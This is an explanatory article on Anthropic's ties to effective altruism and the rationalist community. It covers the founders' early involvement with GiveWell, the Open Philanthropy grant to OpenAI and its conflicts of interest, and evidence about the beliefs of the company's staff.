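# Anthropic and effective altruism: the company's ties to the movement and its public distance from it

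## Effective altruism, the rationalist community and the founding of Anthropic

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the AI model Claude. Seven former employees of OpenAI, a rival laboratory, founded it in January 2021. Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement that uses evidence and reason to find the ways to help others that do the most good. The company and the movement are linked by friendships, staff and money, and they share many beliefs about the dangers of advanced AI, but Anthropic's leaders say they do not identify as effective altruists. Whether that is a fair description depends partly on the facts and partly on what it means to be an effective altruist, which is not straightforward.

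### What effective altruism is

The usual definition of effective altruism comes from William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford and one of the movement's founders. In *Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2017) described it as the project of using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and of acting on the answer. The definition does not specify which charities to support or how much a person must give. MacAskill also distinguished the idea from the community around it, whose values go beyond the definition and include honesty, openness to very different causes, and a willingness to give away a tenth of one's income.

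Effective altruism owes much to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that a stranger dying ten thousand miles away has the same moral claim on us as a child ten yards away. During the 2000s several groups began to put this kind of thinking into practice. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* dates the name to 2012, when members of two young charities coined it for their new umbrella organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Other accounts say the name was chosen in 2011.

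Holden Karnofsky, who later married Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. GiveWell recommends charities by how much good a donation does. This method is most persuasive in its work on bednets, which protect sleepers from malaria-carrying mosquitoes. According to the movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, about $5,500 spent on insecticide-treated nets saves a child's life on average, while governments in countries such as the United States and Britain typically spend over $1 million to save one. The same money saves about 180 times as many lives abroad. To conclude from these figures that they should give abroad, donors must also accept Singer's premise that a foreign child counts for as much as a local one. More than 150,000 donors have used GiveWell's research to give over $2 billion, and the introduction puts the number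 of lives saved at 340,000.

The philosopher Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can in 2009. It runs the movement's best-known pledge, a public promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. People often assume that those who sign it are members of the movement, although MacAskill's definition doesn't require a pledge.

Open Philanthropy is the largest funder associated with EA. It began as a project inside GiveWell and later became independent, and Karnofsky led it for some years. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

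### From malaria nets to artificial intelligence

The same method can be applied to problems other than global poverty. Effective altruists compare problems by asking how large each one is, how much extra effort would help solve it, and how little other people are doing about it. Pandemics rank high by these criteria. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, terrorism has killed around 500,000 people in fifty years and COVID-19 killed more than 21 million in under five, yet the United States has spent about $280 billion a year on counterterrorism and about $8 billion on preventing pandemics. Some researchers in the movement were already arguing in 2014 that a large pandemic might well come within their lifetimes.

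The case for working on AI has the same form but more steps. According to the argument, AI that matches humans at every task is more likely than not this century, and many forecasters expect it within a decade. Technological progress could then speed up dramatically, which might bring abundance but might also give a few people extreme power or lead to AI systems that nobody can control. Very few people work to prevent the bad outcomes. According to the introduction, a few thousand researchers work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to further human values, compared with hundreds of thousands or even millions who are making the systems more powerful.

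Many effective altruists also accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks today. If people not yet born count, a catastrophe that ends civilisation destroys far more than the lives of those alive at the time. But the argument for preventing such a catastrophe does not strictly need longtermism. Suppose a piece of research lowers by just one in a million the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8.2 billion people now living. In expectation, it saves 8,200 lives. At GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life, a donor should be willing to pay about $45 million for that research.

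The one-in-a-million estimate is the weak point of the argument. Researchers can run trials of bednets and count the deaths, but they can't run a trial to show how a grant for alignment research changes the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. The estimate has to come from judgement, and people's judgements differ by several orders of magnitude. Someone can accept everything GiveWell does, reject AI as a cause, and still be an effective altruist by MacAskill's definition.

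AI became one of effective altruism's main causes. The movement's practical examples in *Effective altruism in depth* include the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the alignment teams that people helped to start at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a 2016 research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The agenda's first two authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, went on to co-found Anthropic. Its inclusion shows that the movement regards their work as part of its own history, but not how Amodei and Olah regarded themselves.

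### The rationalist community

The rationalist community, a neighbour of effective altruism, had worried about AI from early on. It formed around a handful of blogs, above all LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in 2009. The community's founding texts are a long series of Yudkowsky's posts about cognitive biases (systematic errors in human judgement) and Bayesian inference (a mathematical rule for revising beliefs as evidence comes in). Rationalists want to hold true beliefs and act effectively on them. Many concluded that a machine far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity, and an institute devoted to that danger, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed alongside the blogs.

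The rationalist community overlaps heavily with effective altruism. Both are strong in the San Francisco Bay Area, where most of the leading AI companies have their offices, and wealthy donors such as Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, have supported both. But effective altruists start from the question of how to help others, while rationalists start from how to think well. People can therefore belong to one community without sharing the other's interests, such as someone who gives to malaria charities on GiveWell's advice but doesn't care about Bayesian inference or AI, or a devoted LessWrong reader who gives nothing to charity. The borders are vague enough that people on the edges call themselves "EA-adjacent" or "rationalist-adjacent". Reluctance to take the label is quite common among people close to both communities, not only at Anthropic.

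Effective altruists argue publicly mainly on the EA Forum, and rationalists on LessWrong. Readers of both sites vote on posts, and the votes add up to a score called karma. A high score usually means that the readers who voted liked the post, but it is poor evidence that the post is right or that the wider community agrees with it.

### The founding of Anthropic

Anthropic's seven co-founders are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Dario is the chief executive, Daniela is the president, and the other five still hold senior posts, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020. Dario had been its vice president of research and had helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the models behind ChatGPT.

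Amodei explained his reasons at a Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. In 2019 and 2020, he and his future co-founders noticed that AI systems improved at all kinds of mental tasks when trained with more computation and data. The group measured the trend on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that it would hold for models costing up to $10 billion. If that was right, the technology would have huge consequences for the economy and national security. And since the models were unpredictable and hard to control, building them carefully mattered a great deal. Amodei said OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted the forecast, but the group did not feel that those leaders took the need for care seriously.

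In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei rejected two other explanations that have circulated for the group's departure: that it disliked OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and that it objected to selling AI products. He pointed out that he had helped commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said the disagreement was over how to do these things cautiously and honestly. He thought it was unproductive to argue with other people's vision, and better to start a company whose good practices competitors would feel pressure to copy.

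At other times he has emphasized trust more. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that he attributed his departure to a loss of faith in the sincerity of OpenAI's leadership, not to a technical disagreement. Business Today (2026) quoted him asking why anyone would argue with people they do not trust and whose vision they do not share. Daniela Amodei gave a gentler account in an interview published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), saying the founders were "running towards something versus running away from something".

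This account comes from one side, years after the event, and from people whose company presents itself as the careful one. In a Wall Street Journal investigation, the journalist Keach Hagey found a more personal quarrel, which Harvey (2026) also discussed in *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*. According to The Decoder's summary of Hagey's report, Amodei clashed with Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, over whether the company might one day sell human-level AI to governments. Amodei found the idea completely unacceptable, but Brockman did not. Later they fought over control of the language models. Amodei tried to limit Brockman's influence, and felt that others were denying him recognition and keeping him out of important meetings, including one with Barack Obama. The two accounts can both be true, because whoever controls a project also decides how carefully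 to run it.

None of these explanations mentions effective altruism. But their central fear, that very capable AI may be hard to control and that its makers may be careless, was one that effective altruists and rationalists had voiced for years. The founders could have adopted it from those communities or reached it by watching their own models improve. Amodei's account favours the second explanation, though both could be true.

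Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it is legally required to balance its shareholders' interests against the public good (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). It listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It ended the day with a market value of about $1.75 trillion.

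### Three senses of "EA"

When someone calls a person or a company "EA", they may mean any of the following:

- **Identity:** the person accepts the label and would call themselves an effective altruist.
- **Ideas:** the person agrees with the movement's main beliefs, for example that one should compare ways of doing good by their results, or that reducing the risk of catastrophe from AI is among the most valuable things anyone can do.
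- **Ties:** the person has worked for the movement's organisations, taken or given money through them, or has friends and family among its members.

The ideas, the label and the ties can easily occur separately, as an invented example shows. Maria, an accountant, compares charities by the number of lives they save per pound and gives a tenth of her salary to buy bednets, but she has never heard of effective altruism and has no ties to it. Her brother Paul has ties to the movement without sharing its ideas or using the label. He keeps the books for an effective altruist charity and shares a flat with two of its staff, but he thinks their calculations cold and gives only to his local theatre.

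The movement's descriptions do not settle which sense is correct. Its home page, *Find the best ways to help others*, presents effective altruism as both a philosophy and a global network of people. *Effective altruism in depth* counts anyone who applies the principles to find better ways of helping as a participant, however little they give and whichever cause they choose. That standard would make Maria a participant without her knowledge. It would also include many people who have heard of the movement and want nothing to do with it, perhaps because of the 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's major donors.

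Each sense also calls for its own kind of evidence. A person's own word is nearly conclusive on identity, although people can change their minds or tailor what they say to an audience. Evidence of shared ideas has to come from what a person has written and decided, and even then they may agree only in part or have reached the same views another way. Ties such as jobs, grants, pledges and marriages leave records, so they are the easiest to check. They are also the easiest to read too much into, since a person can marry an effective altruist, or take a job from one, without adopting any of their beliefs.

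## The founders' ties to GiveWell and Open Philanthropy before 2021

Dario Amodei's ties to GiveWell predate Anthropic by more than a decade. In *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)*, published on GiveWell's blog, he wrote that he had found the charity evaluator in 2008 through a link on an economics blog. He was then a physics graduate student at Princeton and had been giving to organisations in poor countries since 2006. His sister Daniela later remembered him as a GiveWell fan from 2007 or 2008. GiveWell started in 2007, so he was an early follower on either date.

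### The guest post of June 2010

GiveWell published the post on 3 June 2010. Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's other founder, had asked Amodei to explain how he decided where to donate $10,000. Amodei had discussed the decision at length with GiveWell's staff and narrowed the choice to GiveWell's two highest-rated health charities. VillageReach improved the logistics of child vaccination, and Stop TB supplied governments with tuberculosis treatment.

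Amodei began with GiveWell's cost estimates, which were about $545 for VillageReach to prevent an infant's death and $150 to $750 for Stop TB to prevent a death. Neither charity was clearly cheaper, but Stop TB mainly treated adults and VillageReach mainly infants and children. Amodei judged an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse" than an infant's because he thought that adults are capable of deeper experiences and deeper connections with other people. On that weighting, Stop TB would prevent harm equal to one infant's death for between $50 ($150 divided by three) and $375 ($750 divided by two), which is less than VillageReach's $545 even at the high end. Amodei put Stop TB's overall advantage at two to three times, and granted that others could validly weigh the deaths differently.

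He nevertheless gave all the money to VillageReach. He cared most about execution, meaning everything that a cost-effectiveness estimate assumes will go right. He expected complicated projects to go wrong by default, especially in countries without reliable infrastructure, so he looked for a charity whose work involved few steps, each of them checked. For a vaccination programme, he wanted to know whether the vaccines reach the clinics and stay cold on the way, whether health workers give them to children, whether extra money buys more vaccination, and whether anyone measures the result. VillageReach tracked deliveries by phone, helped to power the refrigerators and compared changes in vaccination rates with controls. It had no systematic way to confirm that workers gave the vaccines correctly, but Amodei thought this gap was small enough to accept. Stop TB passed its drugs to governments,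 which then had to diagnose patients and treat them repeatedly through several layers of administration. He was suspicious of this process because he could not see all of it.

Based on cost and execution alone, he would have only slightly preferred VillageReach. He chose it because of the effect his gift might have on other charities. He regarded a donation as a vote on what the charitable sector should look like, and he believed many programmes were probably a waste of money. Rewarding a small charity for careful, unglamorous work might encourage others to take the same care. He hoped his $10,000 would save 20 children, though at $545 each it would save about 18.

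In the comments under the post, a reader who signed as "Parent" told Amodei that he obviously had no children. Karnofsky defended the weighting, citing evidence that the public tends to value the life of a young adult above that of a small child. Toby Ord, who had founded Giving What We Can the year before, objected that the study Karnofsky had cited gave extra weight to the middle years of life. A child who survives will usually live through those years too, he argued, so the study still favoured saving children. Karnofsky replied with other passages from the same study, including the judgement of a 1985 Institute of Medicine committee that a death at age 20 is about twice as great a loss as an infant's.

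In June 2010, the founders of two organisations that became central to effective altruism argued publicly about Amodei's moral calculations. The post is strong evidence that he shared the movement's way of thinking about charity at the time and knew some of its leading people. It can't show that he identified as an effective altruist, because nobody had coined the term yet, and it does not mention AI.

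It also shows that Dario Amodei had limited trust in calculations. By his own estimate Stop TB was the better choice, but he decided against it because too many things could go wrong between the donation and the patient. He spoke about AI in a similar way twelve years later, in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). He said that the argument that AI could threaten humanity has many steps, and that he found it plausible enough to take seriously but preferred to work on problems researchers could already observe in existing models. Effective altruists disagree about how far to trust long chains of reasoning, so this caution does not put him outside the movement. But it does make it unlikely that an abstract argument about the far future would persuade him on its own.

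Journalists have sometimes simplified the post. Shultz (2026) writes in a hostile newsletter article, *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, that Amodei originally leaned towards the tuberculosis charity because of his view of adult and infant deaths. Citing the New York Times, Shultz adds that Amodei later changed his mind. The post contains no such reversal. Amodei held that an adult's death was worse and chose the children's charity anyway, for the reasons above. If the Times meant that he later abandoned the weighting, it must have had another source.

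### The pledge and the conversation with Kaplan

Amodei was also the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. The organization began with 23 founding members, and according to its *Our History*, it launched in November 2009 and had 64 people within a year. If the pledge numbers follow the order of signing, Amodei signed between November 2009 and November 2010, at about the time of the guest post.

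Making this promise is a stronger tie than reading a website. A few dozen people had made it by then, many of them friends and colleagues of Ord, while Amodei was a student on the other side of the Atlantic. But signing then meant something slightly different from signing today, when the movement is well known. Amodei joined a small society of donors who wanted their money to go as far as possible, and volunteers ran it until 2012.

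Jared Kaplan, another of Anthropic's co-founders, remembers having the same interests in those years. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, he told an audience at the Hertz Foundation in April 2025 that he and Amodei had once shared a car to a fellowship event when both were doctoral students. They spent the ride discussing how one might thoroughly investigate which charitable causes do the most good. Kaplan joked about how much largesse the two students had to hand out. (All seven co-founders have since promised to give away 80% of their wealth.)

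Kaplan did not date the ride, but Connors (2026) notes in *Forward Facing* that the Hertz Foundation, which funds doctoral students in science, lists him as a 2005 fellow and Amodei as a 2007 fellow. If the foundation organised the event, the conversation probably took place in 2007 or soon afterwards, close to when Amodei discovered GiveWell. Kaplan told the story nearly two decades later, to a friendly audience, when his company was worth tens of billions of dollars. However, his account fits what Amodei wrote in 2010, and he had no obvious reason to invent it.

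### The shared house and the marriage

Amodei's contact with GiveWell continued after he left Princeton. In December 2012, GiveWell compiled notes of a conversation with eight people, including Amodei and Paul Christiano, who later researched AI alignment at OpenAI (GiveWell, 2012). In 2016, Amodei, Christiano and a third participant, Jacob Steinhardt, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Chris Olah and two others.

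By early 2017 the relationship had become much closer. Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, its executive director. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei. There is little reason to doubt these facts, since Karnofsky's own organisation disclosed them at the time. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, add that Karnofsky and Daniela both lived with Dario, which the disclosure implies only for Karnofsky. Neither account includes the dates when the men moved in together or when Dario began to advise Open Philanthropy.

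Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei made a website for their wedding, which Shultz dates to 2017. A copy of the site survives in a web archive. On a page about the wedding's themes, the couple wrote that they were "both excited about effective altruism" and defined it in the usual way. Effective altruists later argued over whether it was fair to cite the page.

The wedding website is more direct evidence of a tie to the movement than the guest post. By 2017 effective altruism had a name, conferences and large funders, and the couple used the name with approval. The word "both" matters because Daniela Amodei's marriage alone would not show what she believed. The page shows that she knew and liked the movement in 2017, though her view may have changed since. Her excitement about effective altruism does not establish whether she considered herself an effective altruist then or does now.

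### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

One grant involved the closest of these ties. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced that it had recommended giving OpenAI $30 million, or $10 million a year for three years. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gives the same figures.

Open Philanthropy was already at work before 2017, although Mathews and Goldman write in Fortune that Karnofsky, Moskovitz and Tuna founded it that year. Open Philanthropy's *Global Animal Partnership General Support 2016* describes a $500,000 grant to a group that certifies how farms treat their animals. Naik, a writer who followed the organisation, calls it a spin-off from GiveWell in *Open Philanthropy Project*, a personal page. Fortune's date probably reflects Open Philanthropy's formal separation from GiveWell in 2017.

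OpenAI was then a non-profit less than two years old. According to Open Philanthropy, OpenAI first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general funding combined with a partnership. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for more alignment research, serious analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

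Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what OpenAI did with the money. It reasoned that AI capable of transforming society might arrive within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then quite likely be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that study the risks without building the technology. A funder with a seat on the board could help shape such a company while it was still young. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that readers might be surprised that the grant was much larger than its others in the field, but said it was willing to invest a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large effect. Effective altruists use the same kind of reasoning to justify spending money to prevent unlikely catastrophes.

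The conflicts of interest were considerable. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, lived with Amodei and Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who also advised Open Philanthropy. He was about to marry Amodei's sister and would take a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wrote that it considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organisations that best met its criteria, and that it based this judgement "in large part" on the views of its technical advisers. It did not say how many advisers it had or whose views it had relied on. It also did not mention any step to keep Karnofsky, Amodei or Christiano out of the decision.

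Open Philanthropy counted some of these ties in the grant's favour, writing that informal relationships between the two staffs would help them communicate well. This makes some sense, since researchers are likely to tell more to a board member they know and trust than to a stranger. But the same friendships make it harder to judge the recipient impartially. Open Philanthropy wrote that OpenAI's leaders appeared "highly value-aligned with us", an impression that sharing a house could easily create.

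The disclosure shows that Dario Amodei had a working relationship with effective altruism's largest funder in 2017, advising it on technical questions while it was funding his employer. It doesn't prove that friendship decided the grant. OpenAI was one of very few organisations at the front of AI research, and a funder with no friends there might have chosen it too. The money went to OpenAI as an organisation, and nothing on the grant page suggests that either Amodei sibling gained from it personally.

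According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such relationships in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed in order to understand a grant. The OpenAI disclosure stayed up. People had been discussing that grant, since Naik lists a Facebook post he wrote about it on 31 March 2017. For grants after that summer, the lack of a disclosure is therefore poor evidence that no relationship existed.

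Effective altruists still disagree about how much difference the $30 million made. In an EA Forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant who had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky thought OpenAI would certainly have started without the money. The participant thought it would most likely have run short of funds sooner and brought forward its next fundraising and the creation of its for-profit arm, both of which came in 2019. Another participant asked whether OpenAI would have achieved enough by then to persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion. The first participant's account relies partly on the memory of Karnofsky, who took the board seat.

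Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Mathews and Goldman. During that time Daniela Amodei joined OpenAI from the payments company Stripe, and she and her brother Dario both became vice presidents. When they left with colleagues at the end of 2020 to start a competitor, Karnofsky, who was Daniela's husband, was still on OpenAI's board. He left the board the following year, when Anthropic began, and joined Anthropic in 2025.

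### The other co-founders

The evidence about the remaining founders is less direct. In November 2026 the New York Times published an investigation of Dario Amodei. According to Shultz's summary, it traced his involvement in effective altruism to 2008, described his friendship with Karnofsky, and reported that other Anthropic co-founders had shown a strong interest in the movement when they lived together in a house in San Francisco. Shultz does not name these co-founders or say whether this was the house in Open Philanthropy's disclosure.

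The guest post and the grant page confirm the first part of the Times account. The claim about the other co-founders depends on what people told Times reporters about conversations at home years earlier. They may well be right, but "a strong interest" could mean anything from signing the pledge to enjoying debates about effective altruism.

The founders usually say they came to know one another through work. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Dario Amodei said that the seven had known one another for a long time through OpenAI, Google Brain and physics, and that all of them had thought about AI safety for years. He described the group as empirical, more inclined to experiments than to philosophy. In a conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic recorded, Chris Olah said he met Amodei and Kaplan, then postdocs, on his first visit to the Bay Area, when he was 19. He and Amodei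 later sat side by side at Google Brain. These accounts are compatible with the Times's report, because colleagues can also be housemates, and Amodei and Kaplan were discussing which charities do the most good before either worked on AI.

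## Effective altruists and rationalists on Anthropic's staff

Outsiders can trace individual founders' ties to effective altruism through a blog post, a pledge and a grant disclosure, but the rest of Anthropic's staff are harder to describe. The company has published no survey of its employees' beliefs or backgrounds, and no outside researcher appears to have conducted one. Claims about how many effective altruists work there therefore rest on individual cases or personal impressions. People who have shared their impressions give no figures, but they mostly agree that effective altruists were common among the early staff and that the company still employs a good many.

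### The early staff

In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls that about forty people worked in the company's San Francisco office when he joined in late 2022. One day at lunch, someone remarked that they were all there because they were worried about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. One of Vendrov's teammates replied that some of them had come because the technology was cool and they wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on.

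The first speaker evidently assumed that everyone at the table shared the worry, which suggests that most of the staff did, though the reply shows that some did not. Vendrov warns that he wrote down very little at the time, changed some personal details and reconstructed only the gist of what people said. He was also in a junior role, and his memories cover about eight months.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a journalist's account, likewise reports that most of the early employees came from the AI safety community and that many also came from effective altruism. Nolan spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company. The two groups are not the same, because people in AI safety research include rationalists, effective altruists, and computer scientists who came to the subject through their own work and have no interest in either community. Worry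 about existential risk is therefore good evidence that a person shared one idea with effective altruists, but it doesn't show that they had ties to the movement or used the label.

### Routes from the movement to the company

Effective altruists could find jobs at Anthropic without knowing its founders, because the movement has its own institutions for steering people into useful work. The best known is 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded in 2011 and named after the length of a typical career (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). It gives career advice, lists AI among the world's most pressing problems, and runs a job board for vacancies it thinks could do a lot of good. It has recommended jobs at Anthropic for years.

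At the movement's EA Global conferences, attendees spend much of their time in one-to-one meetings, where people considering a career change can question someone who already does the work. Fellowships such as MATS, a programme in Berkeley, offer a longer trial by pairing newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors, some of them at Anthropic. By the end, fellows have a research project to show employers and a mentor who has seen their work.

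Some effective altruists want to close these routes. In a 2025 discussion on the EA Forum, one critic argued that 80,000 Hours should stop listing Anthropic's jobs and that EA Global should stop welcoming the company, because both helped it look safer than it was. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion agreed that the company benefits whenever the movement leads someone to work there. Neither offered figures, and there seem to be no public figures on how many employees arrived by each route. Such figures would be only a rough guide to what employees believe, because anyone can use a job board and a committed effective altruist can apply through the company's own website.

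Anthropic also screens applicants for their motives. Daniela Amodei has said the company has held a culture interview since its first day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fore (2026) reported in Fortune that interviewers had begun asking candidates about the money they might make, amid concern that AI workers were putting money ahead of the mission. Posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, suggest that interviewers were already asking this in 2025.

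Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and resigned in 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) still wrote that Anthropic selects for altruistic employees and leaders. His praise carries some weight because the letter as a whole is critical. But a company can choose people who want to do good without choosing effective altruists. The selection may also be getting less reliable. Axios reported that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews, which can presumably teach them how somebody who cares about the mission would answer.

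### What employees say about themselves

A few employees have publicly called themselves effective altruists. In the same EA Forum discussion, an employee wrote under a pseudonym that they identified as an effective altruist, knew many colleagues who did too, and got enormous value from the community. They called Anthropic "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", but vastly less so than actual effective altruist organisations.

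This is probably the most useful description of the staff, because it comes from someone inside the company who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the connection when its leaders were playing it down. The comparison also rules out the two extreme views, that effective altruism has nothing to do with Anthropic and that Anthropic is just another of the movement's organisations. But it is consistent with a wide range of estimates of how many employees are effective altruists. Most large companies employ hardly any, so a firm where one employee in thirty accepted the label might already stand out.

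The phrase "many colleagues" is weak evidence of what share of Anthropic's staff are effective altruists. People tend to befriend like-minded people, and an effective altruist at Anthropic will meet others at dinners and conferences as well as at work. If the company had 1,000 employees and 50 were effective altruists, one of them might easily know 30 of the others and could truthfully call that many. An engineer with other interests might work there for a year without noticing any. The employee also claimed no special insight into what the co-founders believed.

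Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined early, gave a different impression when she told Wired that she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism was not a theme of the organisation. Both statements can be accurate, since a company can employ many effective altruists and still make its decisions without mentioning effective altruism.

### Askell's background

Askell's ties to the movement are among the best documented of any employee's. She was the 67th person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, probably not long after November 2010. In 2025 her personal website still mentioned her membership, which suggests that she still stood by the pledge she had made as a student.

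The pledge commits people to giving, which they can continue after leaving the movement that suggested it. Participants in the forum discussion pointed out that the 46th signatory has since said effective altruism became too stupid for him.

Her doctoral thesis was about infinite ethics, a problem for anyone who judges actions by the total good they produce. Suppose the universe contains infinitely many happy people. Their total happiness is infinite, so saving another thousand people does not increase it. If there are infinitely many unhappy people too, the total is not even defined. In either case, someone who only adds up welfare has no reason to prefer saving the thousand to letting them die. Philosophers have looked for rules that favour saving them without relying on a total. One candidate is that a world is better than another if it is better for at least one person and worse for nobody.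 But this rule can't rank two worlds when some people do better in the first and others do better in the second, as is the case in most real choices.

The problem matters to effective altruists because they compare actions by their results, and to longtermists because they add up welfare over very long periods. It also interests philosophers outside the movement. A participant in the forum discussion argued that Askell had almost certainly gone into AI for effective altruist reasons, since she did so in 2018, when few philosophers with good academic prospects were making that move, though he admitted he had no direct evidence. His guess is reasonable, but someone who had thought hard about ethics might also have found AI important or interesting without the movement's influence.

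Askell was also married to MacAskill. In *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, a hostile column in the online magazine Spiked, Orlowski writes that the couple both took the surname MacAskill and that she shortened hers to Askell after the divorce. The marriage ended before Anthropic existed. It shows that she knew the movement closely in its first years, as her pledge and thesis already suggest, but it is almost no evidence of what she believes now.

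### Earlier jobs and published work

Work at an effective altruist organisation is usually stronger evidence than a friendship or a signature, because it takes up years. How strong the evidence is depends on the job, but someone who researched the movement's central questions must at least have taken them seriously.

Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, did that kind of research at Open Philanthropy and was one of the people who moved from there to Anthropic in 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that he had worked full-time at Open Philanthropy since the beginning of 2019 and had led a team that examined the beliefs behind its spending on AI. The team investigated how soon transformative AI might arrive, how fast it might then improve, how much it might change the economy, and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. It based its approach partly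 on GiveWell's public write-ups on malaria nets, which let a sceptical reader check the reasoning. Carlsmith described both jobs under his own name, and his case shows that Anthropic and the effective altruism movement have close ties and share many ideas.

Evan Hubinger was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the rationalist community's institute for studying the dangers of AI, before he joined Anthropic in 2023. He has published research on LessWrong both before and since. Carlsmith also announced his move to Anthropic there. What someone posts on LessWrong is better evidence of their views than the fact that they post there. Many readers of alignment research use the site, so researchers who want comments have a practical reason to post on it. A technical post about detecting deception in a language model does not show whether its author shares other rationalist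 beliefs.

Anthropic has also hired a researcher to lead its work on model welfare, the question of whether AI systems might have experiences or interests that matter morally. Both critics and sympathisers have taken this as a sign of effective altruism, whose adherents discussed the question early. The appointment shows that the company takes seriously an idea most firms would have dismissed. But it is weaker evidence about the staff than a job history like Carlsmith's, because philosophers of mind have long discussed whether machines could be conscious, and an employer can find the question important without having learned it from effective altruists.

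All these cases were easy to find, so they may not be representative. People who write essays about their careers or put a pledge on their website are more visible than those who keep quiet. Some employees may hide a connection that they think could embarrass them, and those with no connection rarely say so. Even fifty well-documented cases would not show whether they made up most of the effective altruists at Anthropic or a small part of them.

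### Reporters' impressions

Journalists who talk to many employees can partly correct for this, although they have not produced a count either. In *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, an article in The Information about the coming stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI, Woo observed that many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism. If such ties are common across the leading AI companies, some of the effective altruists at Anthropic are there because the company hires AI researchers, and would be there even if its founders had no connection to the movement.

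Shultz wrote on the day of Anthropic's listing that the company employed a number of new millionaires and billionaires who were open effective altruists, "hiding in plain sight", or at least "EA-curious". These categories are so wide that hardly any evidence could count against the claim. Even an employee who denies being an effective altruist could be counted as hiding it, and "EA-curious" could describe anyone who has read an article about malaria nets and agreed with it.

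The journalist Jasmine Sun talked with dozens of employees for a November 2026 essay in the New York Times, which Shultz quotes. She reported that when staff talked about the listing, they most often discussed how to allocate the stock in their charitable accounts. Sun has no evident stake in the matter. She writes on her website that she does not belong to any camp, effective altruism included, and the 80,000 Hours podcast introduced her as a writer who goes to the AI world's parties and seeks out people from all its factions.

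Sun's dozens of conversations are a better sample than one lunch or one forum comment, but she chose whom to approach, and those who agreed to talk may have been unusually reflective or unusually proud of their giving. Her observation is also about charity in general. Newly rich people with no interest in effective altruism set up charitable accounts too, sometimes because an accountant has told them about the tax relief. Employees comparing charities by what each donation achieves, as Amodei and Kaplan did in the car as students, would be better evidence of the movement's influence.

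### A smaller share of a larger company

Anthropic has grown so much since 2022 that even a perfect description of its staff then would be a poor guide to its staff today. Fortune alone published three headcounts in the second half of 2026. Fore gave more than 2,500 employees in August, Quiroz-Gutierrez gave 3,500 in October in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*, and Nolan gave more than 5,000 in late November. Anthropic was hiring quickly, but it is unlikely to have doubled in three months, so some of these figures were probably out of date when they appeared or counted different groups of workers.

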